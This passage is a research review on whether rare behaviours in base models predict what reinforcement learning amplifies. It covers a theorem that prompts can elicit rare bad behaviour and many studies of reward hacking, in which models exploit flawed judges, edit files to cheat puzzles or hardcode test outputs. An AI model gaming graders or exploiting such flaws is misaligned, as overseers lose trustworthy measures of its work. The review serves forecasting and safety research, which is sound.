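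Training that makes a harmful behavior rare usually leaves it some probability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, this is enough for some prompt to bring the behavior out. They describe a language model as a mixture of two components:

model = w × (badly behaved component) + (1 − w) × (well-behaved component).

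A prompt changes the weights, because text that is more likely under one component shifts the mixture toward it. Let d measure how easy it is to tell the components apart, so that each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by at least about e^d on average. A prompt of

(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences is then enough to make the model behave almost as badly as the bad component, where ε is how close it has to get.

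The prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Wolf and colleagues estimate that d could be between 5 and 20 for models in the LLaMA family. Making the bad component 10,000 times rarer adds 9.2 to the logarithm, which lengthens the prompt by about two sentences at d = 5 and half a sentence at d = 20. A developer could sample n answers and release only the best-behaved one, but this adds only log n to the logarithm.

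Post-training could even make the behavior easier to bring out with a prompt. In their experiments, d was about five times larger for a post-trained model than for a base model, so they conjectured that training on human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct. Suppose post-training lowers w from 10^−4 to 10^−8 and raises d from 4 to 20. With ε = 0.01, the prompt needed to bring out the behavior shrinks from about four sentences to just over one, even though the behavior is 10,000 times rarer without a prompt.

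The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, and that prompt may be one no ordinary user would write. It also assumes that the model divides into two distinct components. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components, so they used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. In a test with Llama 2 13B, behavior deteriorated after roughly the three sentences their estimates implied.

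If the theorem's assumptions hold and two models each keep some weight on a bad component that behaves equally badly in both, the worst possible query is about equally bad for both models. Worst-query risk can therefore distinguish such models only if it is defined over a stated number of queries from a stated source.

### Changing a behavior's starting probability

Clay and colleagues directly tested the effect of starting probability. They chose a movie quote as the target behavior and made three versions of each of four models. One was unmodified, one was trained to make the quote more likely, and one was trained to suppress it. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded the exact quote. The table shows the share of 10,000 outputs containing the quote and the change in odds calculated from those figures.

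| Model | Version | Before | After | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | × 27,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | × 23 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | × 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Made more likely | 42.8% | 100.0% | – |
| Qwen2-7B | Made more likely | 28.75% | 99.6% | × 620 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Made more likely | 14.04% | 98.7% | × 460 |
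| Qwen2-1.5B | Made more likely | 7.96% | 92.5% | × 140 |

All four suppressed versions stayed at 0.00%. The unmodified models ranked in the same order before and after training, but the odds changed by very different factors, even though the reward was the same. For Qwen2-1.5B, the odds grew 140-fold when the starting rate was about 8% and only 2.3-fold when it was 0.3%. Small initial differences became much larger, as we would expect if there had not yet been enough examples of the rarer behaviors to learn from. Qwen2-7B's rate stayed flat for about 40 steps before rising sharply, so longer runs might have raised some of the others too.

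Clay and colleagues then changed the reward to give partial credit for text similar to the quote. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. They saw a larger effect on a competition math problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 3.9% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, and a reward for each correct intermediate step raised it to 92.2%. A version trained to avoid the answer learned some of the steps from partial credit but still never reached the answer. The math results come from a single problem, with 128 samples per result.

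Partial credit complicates forecasts based on tail estimates. If training rewards small steps toward a harmful behavior, the complete behavior could emerge even if its starting probability was negligible. A developer would also have to estimate the probability of the early steps.

### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes existing behavior more common. If it only amplifies existing behavior, a thorough enough search of the base model would reveal everything a reward could bring out. Most of the evidence comes from math and coding problems, where the behavior of interest is a correct answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

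Yue and colleagues argue that current post-training methods mostly amplify outputs the base model can already produce. Trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

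The formula can explain the gains but not the losses. If correct answers get higher reward than wrong ones, the formula predicts that they become more likely on every problem, so no problem should become harder. The losses must come from the departures described above, such as rare solutions that training never sampled. Adding a weak KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

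The developers of the ProRL model series argued instead that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ProRL models with their starting model question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never had, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved.

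Those counts also show how well the starting model's rare successes predicted what the trained model would solve. The trained model solved 93% of the 2,563 questions that the starting model had solved at least once, and 6% of the 841 that it had never solved. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average will often miss it in a sample of that size. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on another model's solutions, so this was not a test of a base model.

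Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs may depend on whether the model was fine-tuned first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during training. Applying it directly to a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They attribute the narrowing that others had reported to the fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning. They also found that base checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning, and suggest using a base checkpoint's pass@k to predict whether reinforcement learning will work.

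However, 32 attempts are too few to distinguish a new ability from a rare one. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 3% chance of solving it in 32 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 97%, even though training has only amplified an existing ability. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints also failed to improve, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of the main results.

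Training on a teacher's solutions can extend what a model can do. Averaged over five models, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. Three rounds of training, each beginning with a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. A small amount of new training data could therefore introduce harmful behavior that no measurement of the base model would have found.

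Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of post-training depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training amplifies them. Other models can perform every step but never combine them, or cannot perform some of the steps. Qu tested this with three small models that had to apply two operations in sequence to strings of digits. For each model, one starting checkpoint performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the checkpoint based on Gemma-3-1B reached an average accuracy of 47.6%, while the other two still solved nothing.

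The initial test may have missed this behavior because it was so rare. According to the training logs, the Gemma checkpoint solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before training, which means at least 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. If its success rate was about that low on the test problems too, there was a 64% chance that all 9,600 test attempts would fail. After training, a behavior that had started with a probability of roughly 0.005% was one of the model's most common responses.

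In another pair of Qu's checkpoints, both from Qwen2.5-1.5B, success over repeated attempts predicted which would be more accurate after training, while the average success rate did not. Before training, the first checkpoint succeeded on 4.6% of its attempts and the second on only 0.5%, but the second solved slightly more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (9.3% against 7.3%). After training, the second had an accuracy of 39.9% and the first 31.1%. However, the difference in problems solved at least once came from only three problems out of 150.

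## Do rare behaviors in the starting model show what reinforcement learning will amplify?

Among unwanted behaviors, reward hacking has the best evidence from both before and after training. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers can choose a grader with a known flaw, measure how often the starting model exploits it, and track that rate throughout reinforcement learning.

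This evidence is a limited guide to forecasting harm from a base model. Most of the starting models were already instruction-tuned, and the exploits were mostly worthless answers or faulty code that nobody relied on, so fooling the automatic grader was not the same as harming a user.

### Frequency times judge error

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only when the model produces it and the judge rewards it. The study's predictor, exposure, multiplies the two rates:

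exposure = how often the starting model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Each exposure below is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. It equals the probability that an output is a rewarded exploit times the number of outputs per step, which is 256.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, which the researchers trained on math problems with GRPO. A second language model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers studied 14 patterns that can fool such judges, including stray symbols, random characters and bare claims that the answer is correct. They submitted each pattern to seven judges on 471 problems. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted one pattern on 90%.

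The original model hardly ever produced these patterns, so the researchers added them through fine-tuning. They trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The researchers made three starting models and rotated these shares so that each pattern had each share once. A pattern's share was therefore unrelated to how easily it fooled a judge.

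They then carried out 36 main runs of 300 steps, three of them from a model without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

| Predictor | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
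| Judge's error rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUROC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen pattern the model went on to exploit had scored higher than a randomly chosen pattern it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC values here cover the 24 runs with the four main judges, in which the model went on to exploit only nine patterns.

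The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict whether models would learn to exploit it. Of two related judges, one was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers and the other on 93.3%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

Starting frequency alone did worst of the three, but this is limited evidence against tail estimates because the experiment varied starting frequency over a narrow range. The highest dose was only 13 times the lowest, while the judges' error rates ranged from zero to 90%. In an ordinary starting model, the frequencies of different behaviors could differ by factors of thousands.

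The 12 runs also came from just three starting models, whose fine-tuning examples were about a quarter planted patterns. The researchers therefore added six runs with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one run, the starting model produced the first pattern in 2.1% of its outputs and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. It produced the second in 0.6% of its outputs and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.35. The first pattern took hold at step 60, and the second never did.

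The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been wrong in four of them, and predictions based only on starting frequency would have been wrong in the other two. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule to imitate a repaired judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the judge's error rate did not predict it in any.

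### Hard problems and later takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take hold.

The likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, which here had eight. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer gets a weight of

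√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The weight is about 1.9 when 20% of answers are accepted, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.7 when 64% are accepted, as on the easy ones. An exploit on a hard problem therefore has over two and a half times the effect of one on an easy problem. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

The comparison with other answers also explains the one failed prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the starting model's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer. In a secondary analysis, a score that subtracts this overall acceptance rate had an AUROC of 0.993, slightly higher than that of exposure.

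In six of the runs described so far, a second pattern became common later, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early in a run, the judge rejects most answers to hard problems, so a pattern it often accepts scores above average. Once the first exploit makes up most of the group, the average rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still spread. Three of the later patterns had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, but they had replaced the first exploit by step 300.

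Exposure in the starting model therefore predicts the first exploit better than it predicts the final one. The final exploit may matter more for forecasting worst-case behavior after training.

### Patterns too rare to take hold

Before the researchers planted any patterns, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 outputs matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the patterns' combined exposure would have been 0.028, or about eight rewarded exploits in a 300-step run. In the main runs, the patterns that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. None of the three runs without planted patterns led to exploitation.

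The lowest exposure of any pattern that took hold in the main runs was 1.92, so at least 0.75% of the starting model's outputs were exploits that the judge would accept. A sample of 4,000 outputs would contain about 30. Every exploit that took hold was therefore common enough to count by ordinary sampling, and special methods for estimating tiny probabilities would have added nothing. The study supports multiplying frequency by judge error, but it does not test whether it is useful to know a frequency as low as one in a million.

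Such a frequency could matter in a much longer run. In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the step at which the first exploit took hold was roughly 281 divided by its exposure, or about step 140 for an exposure of 2. Extending this relationship to the natural exposure of 0.028 gives a wait of about 11,000 steps, but that is far outside the data, and the relationship may not hold for rare patterns.

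*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, measured how long rarer behaviors take to emerge in training. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story, with a hidden bonus for using a particular harmless word. It repeated this with six words that the model used at different rates before training.

| Share of starting outputs with the word | Steps until half of outputs had it |
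|---|---|
| 83.59% | 0 |
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is no frequency below which a hack is safe, and that rare hacks just take longer. The table supports this only down to 0.16%. All six frequencies match whole-number counts out of 640 outputs, which would make 0.16% a single occurrence. The true frequency could then be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

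Above 1%, halving a word's starting frequency added only three to five steps. If that continued, going from 1% to one in a million would add about 40 to 70 steps. If the wait were inversely proportional to frequency, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, it would become 10,000 times longer. The first rule has to fail eventually, because each run had only 100 steps of 128 outputs. If training didn't make it more common, a word with a frequency of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance of appearing even once in those 12,800 outputs.

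Task difficulty also affected how quickly the model learned to hack in a second set of experiments, where Prime Intellect combined the hidden bonus with a score for following writing instructions. When the model had to satisfy every instruction, which it almost never managed, half of the outputs contained the word after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when the task was trivially easy, and 77 when the model could gradually improve by satisfying more of seven instructions. An easy task did not protect against hacking because the bonus was added to the task score. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so an exploit could add nothing.

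### Starting rates that all look like zero

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary measurement can reveal little when hacking is rare in the starting model. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in the form of a small program. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the files, and the researchers could check which it had done. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight existing models, only two learned to cheat.

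They then had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write about 16,000 solutions for the other models to imitate. They kept the solutions that passed the puzzle's own test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After fine-tuning on this data, all the models still had cheating rates close to zero. But most began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on over 96% of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, hardly ever cheated.

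A tail estimate might have distinguished the Qwen models from the Llama models, but Khalifa and colleagues did not make one. The difference could also come from how readily each model learns from a reward.

The frequency of cheating in the fine-tuning data affected both when hacking started and how common it became. In three smaller models, with the amount of data held fixed, hacking started later when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were. When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore learn more from searching the fine-tuning data for cheats than from sampling the fine-tuned model.

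Reward hacking does not always emerge, even when the training problems have many exploitable flaws. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

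In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) asked when hacking would become dominant, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs of two sizes of Qwen3 model on coding problems. In most runs, the flaw that allowed hacking was that the model could supply its own test of its code.

They cite Prime Intellect's experiments (Li, 2026) for the view that a higher starting frequency leads to earlier hacking. Their own runs did not reliably follow that pattern. A starting model with a higher hacking rate could take much longer to reach the halfway point than one with a lower rate. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of outputs per problem, and the timing varied even between runs with identical settings.

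SimHack, their simulator, tracks three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and then adjusts the probabilities for all problems, because learning to hack on one can make hacking more likely on another. Deng and colleagues fitted these adjustments to ten runs of the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted how the larger, 4-billion-parameter model would behave under eight training set-ups that they had not used to fit the simulator.

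Across the eight set-ups, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its rank correlation with the actual onset was 0.85. The error for one set-up was exactly zero, probably because hacking never became dominant and the onset defaulted to the end of the run. The average error for the other seven was 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used five real runs of each set-up to predict five others, which gave an error of 23.5%. All ten runs came from one pool, so whenever the five used for prediction happened to be early, the other five were late. This inflates the error and makes the simulator look better by comparison than it should.

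Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to relatively early hacking.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that a measurement of the starting model predicted exploitation very well, while Deng and colleagues, who developed SimHack, found that the starting hacking rate was not enough to predict it. The results differ mainly because the studies made different comparisons. The first compared patterns within a run, where the learning rate, problems and number of outputs were the same for all of them. These settings can speed up or slow down every pattern without changing which comes first. Deng and colleagues compared different runs, where the settings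 determined much of the timing.

The first study's results on timing fit this explanation. When the researchers changed the fine-tuning data to include just two planted patterns, exposure still identified the first exploit every time, but the exploits took hold earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. All six fell within the prediction range, but that range was wide, spanning steps 44 to 153 in one run.

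The two studies also measured different things. The hacking rate in SimHack's main environment included attempts that failed to earn the reward, so it was closer to starting frequency than to exposure. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, starting frequency was also a weak predictor of timing. Across the 14 patterns that took hold in the main runs, its rank correlation with the onset step was −0.51, compared with −0.84 for exposure. Deng and colleagues did not test exposure, which might have predicted their onsets better than the hacking rate did.

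SimHack still depends on measuring the starting model carefully, because its simulator needs each problem's own starting probabilities. In the main environment, Deng and colleagues estimated these from 1,024 outputs on each of 992 problems, or about a million outputs in all. If a problem produced no hacks, they replaced the zero with a small positive number. A tail estimate could supply a better number, though nobody has tested whether this would improve the predictions.

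### Hacks that come along with good answers

Reinforcement learning can also amplify two hacks with the same starting frequency by different amounts, because one tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praising answers. They trained Qwen3-4B under eight combinations of bias and task, and hacking emerged in six of them, between steps 68 and 478.

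For each combination, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the biased feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
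| Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the more a feature correlated with good answers, the sooner the model exploited it. Six runs are too few to separate the effect of this correlation from the effects of other differences between the biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two combinations produced no hacking because the features were too rare, but they did not test this.

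Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a formula that helps explain the pattern. Let p be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, and z the log-odds that an accepted output is a hack. In an idealized version of training with no sampling noise, z changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (L + q × D²).

D measures how much the parameter changes that favor hacks differ from those that favor correct answers. L is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers, and negative if it makes them less likely. The second term makes hacking reinforce itself, but it is proportional to q, the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. If one accepted output in 1,000 is a hack, this term is a thousandth of D². The early growth of a rare hack therefore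 depends mainly on L, and the hack's frequency alone isn't enough to predict whether it will grow.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no record of the model's outputs and the grader's verdicts, however long, can reveal which accepted answers are wrong. This also limits the use of exposure, because the judge's error rate has to be measured on answers known to be wrong. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* met this condition by using patterns that are never valid answers, but a developer can't do the same for an exploit nobody has thought of.

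### Signs of hacking before it is common

EleutherAI has tried importance sampling on reward hacks that were still rare. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, on one set of coding exploits and watched for others to emerge. To make those other exploits more common, it trained a second copy of the model to produce exploits, then had the model under test continue from the first few words of that copy's reasoning.

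The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, importance sampling gave a hacking rate of 3 × 10^−9, while ordinary sampling gave 2.9 × 10^−4, about 100,000 times higher. The ordinary figure came from only a few successes in about 10,000 attempts, but so few successes can't explain such a large gap. EleutherAI found that most early exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention exploits. The second copy was a lopsided proposal because it mostly wrote reasoning about deliberate exploits, so it missed the most common route to a hack.

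The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from ten in which it did not. This was an easy test, though, because eight of those ten cases came from models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so it is not yet known whether the method can predict the outcome of a reinforcement learning run.

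In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs during reinforcement learning itself. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on coding problems with flawed tests. To measure an ability they call PRIME, after the paper's title, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions at regular checkpoints and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two other language models scored the replies.

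The scores rose in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, a rate of at least 25% in two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. About 40 steps earlier, a combined score, the share of known hacks on which the model did well on all three questions, passed 0.35. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, those with a high combined score had a rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

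Those scores give an early warning during a run, but they don't provide a forecast before the run starts. Beigi and colleagues also found corresponding directions in the model's activations, and activation along them rose slightly earlier than the scores. But they calculated these directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had begun, so a developer could not have used them in time.

In another experiment, they replaced the flawed tests with accurate ones partway through training. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the combined score stayed above 0.7. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that rarely hacks can therefore resume hacking quickly, although it may have done so faster here partly because it restarted at 3% instead of a lower rate. An instruction-tuned starting model could also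 have a low hacking rate but resume quickly if its earlier training included flawed rewards.

Some of these experiments connect hacking a grader to behavior on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles, and the share of its passing solutions to an unrelated coding test that appeared to be hacks rose from 3% to 38%. Beigi and colleagues gave their checkpoints questions unrelated to code and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the combined score and the rate of misaligned answers. Both rise as training continues, so they would correlate strongly even if neither caused the other. The combined score rose about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers, but in checkpoints of a model already learning to hack, not in a base model.

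## Do tail estimates forecast worst-case behavior better than average rates?

No study seems to have measured both tail estimates and average rates on several base models and compared how well they predict the models' worst behavior after post-training. Jones and colleagues found that fitting only the highest scores gave better forecasts than fitting all of them, but their forecasts were for the same model they had measured. The other relevant studies each lack at least one part of this comparison, and much of the best evidence concerns correct answers to math problems.

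### The closest experiments on harm

Sam and colleagues came closest to the right design, because they gave four base models the same post-training and then ran an automated jailbreak search against them.

One comparison tested models using the sampling method that drops risky partial answers. The model that had safety material from the start of training had the lowest average rate of harmful answers on ordinary harmful requests, but the models that got this material 20% or 60% of the way through were significantly more robust to the jailbreak search. The average rates did not predict this result. A tail estimate might have, but the researchers did not make one. Their ordinary tests averaged five samples and allowed only the ten most likely tokens at each step, which excludes many rare outputs.

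Schwarzer and Niekum measured how likely one model was to leak a password it had to keep secret, before and after fine-tuning. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with the password. One kind of fine-tuning lowered the highest leak probability by 44.5 orders of magnitude and the median by 29.7. A gentler kind lowered the highest by only 2.6 and the median by 6.2. The gap between the worst prompt and a typical one therefore shrank in the first case and grew in the second. Both kinds of fine-tuning started from the same model, so measurements of that model alone could not have predicted both results.

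Reward hacking provides some support for looking at rare behavior. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, a program could earn the full reward by passing only the example tests. Early on, most programs that did so were ordinary mistakes, and few hardcoded the expected outputs, yet hardcoding came to dominate training. An average over both kinds would mostly have measured the mistakes. A forecast based on frequency alone would have wrongly predicted that the mistakes would dominate, which fits the results on exposure in the previous section.

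### Success in repeated attempts at math

The strongest evidence for tail estimates comes from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on worked math solutions in many different ways. They measured each resulting model's average success rate and its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows how well each measure predicted the models' ranking by accuracy after reinforcement learning.

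| What varied in the fine-tuning | Model | Rank correlation for average success | Rank correlation for pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes over it | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes over it | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Which examples the data contained | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Which examples the data contained | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

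Pass@64 was a better predictor than the average success rate in every comparison. A likely reason is that GRPO learns from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds, so occasional successes matter more than you would expect from their small effect on the average.

This result may not hold for harmful behavior. Pass@64 rarely detects very rare successes, since a problem with a 0.01% success rate per sample has only a 0.6% chance of counting as solved. The study also predicted average accuracy over seven benchmarks, not the worst result on any query. Finally, training rewarded the rare behavior in this study, whereas safety training penalizes rare harmful behavior. The result is therefore more relevant to reward hacking than to harm that post-training suppresses.

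The experiments also included one actual base model, Qwen3-4B. Kang and colleagues left it out of these comparisons because its versions all reached similar accuracy after reinforcement learning, leaving little to predict. When only the amount of training data and the number of passes over it varied, a model's prediction error on worked solutions it had not trained on did about as well as pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. This error also takes less compute to measure.

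### Which problems will post-training fix?

Duan made predictions for individual problems instead of whole models. The study started from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had already been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, and Qwen2.5-Math was a base model specialized in math. Duan collected eight post-training runs of the first and ten of the second, mostly published by different research groups.

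The main analysis covered problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts, usually 256 per problem. It measured how much post-training raised the success rate on each problem.

A weak correlation could mean that a predictor is poor or that the outcome is mostly random. To distinguish these possibilities, Duan repeatedly split the runs into two halves and checked how well the halves' average gains agreed. This agreement gives a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach. The table compares this ceiling with the correlations for signals available before training.

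| Predictor of the average gain | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Log-probability of a complete correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of the least likely token in that solution | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Success rate of a larger model from the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Best combination of all signals | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

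The gains were highly predictable in principle, but the best signal for DeepSeek-R1-Distill captured only 30% of what could be predicted (0.52² / 0.95²).

The log-probability of a complete solution is the closest of these to a tail estimate, because one exact solution is usually far too improbable to sample. It did much better than the success rate on the first model but only slightly better on the second. Even on the first, the 95% intervals overlap (0.26 to 0.59 against 0.01 to 0.35). The analysis excluded problems that the starting model never solved, so it does not cover still rarer successes.

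Gains in a single earlier run predicted a new run's gains better than the best signal from the starting model did. The correlations were 0.52 versus 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and 0.34 versus 0.17 for Qwen2.5-Math. Some of this difference was an artifact, because both runs' gains were calculated by subtracting the same noisy estimate of the starting success rate. With separate estimates, the earlier run was still the better predictor, with correlations of 0.37 versus 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and 0.28 versus 0.16 for Qwen2.5-Math.

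The method requires an earlier run from the same starting model, which limits its use with a new base model. Average gains from the two starting models correlated at only 0.25, so runs from one were a poor guide to the other.

The gain was also harder to predict than the final success rate. On the rarely solved problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's starting success rate correlated at 0.57 with its final success rate but only 0.14 with its gain.

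### Forecasts from the training data

Another approach uses the post-training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the side effects of fine-tuning without fine-tuning the model. They run the model on each training example, record its activations at the last token, and average these over the examples. They then multiply the average by a number α and add it to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. Their forecast is the rate of unwanted answers the model gives. On Qwen3-14B, this took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning.

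Some training sets looked harmless but shifted the model's preferences, for example toward pandas. Others contained ordinary instructions or code, and the researchers measured how often the model gave unsafe answers after training on them.

| Behavior and training data | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Preference for the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
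| Preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Preference for New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions that mention safety | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answers, instructions that do not | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecast had the right direction in seven of eight cases, but the sizes were often far off. It also poorly ranked the four data sets tested for unsafe answers. It rated both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, but both sets of code turned out to be riskier.

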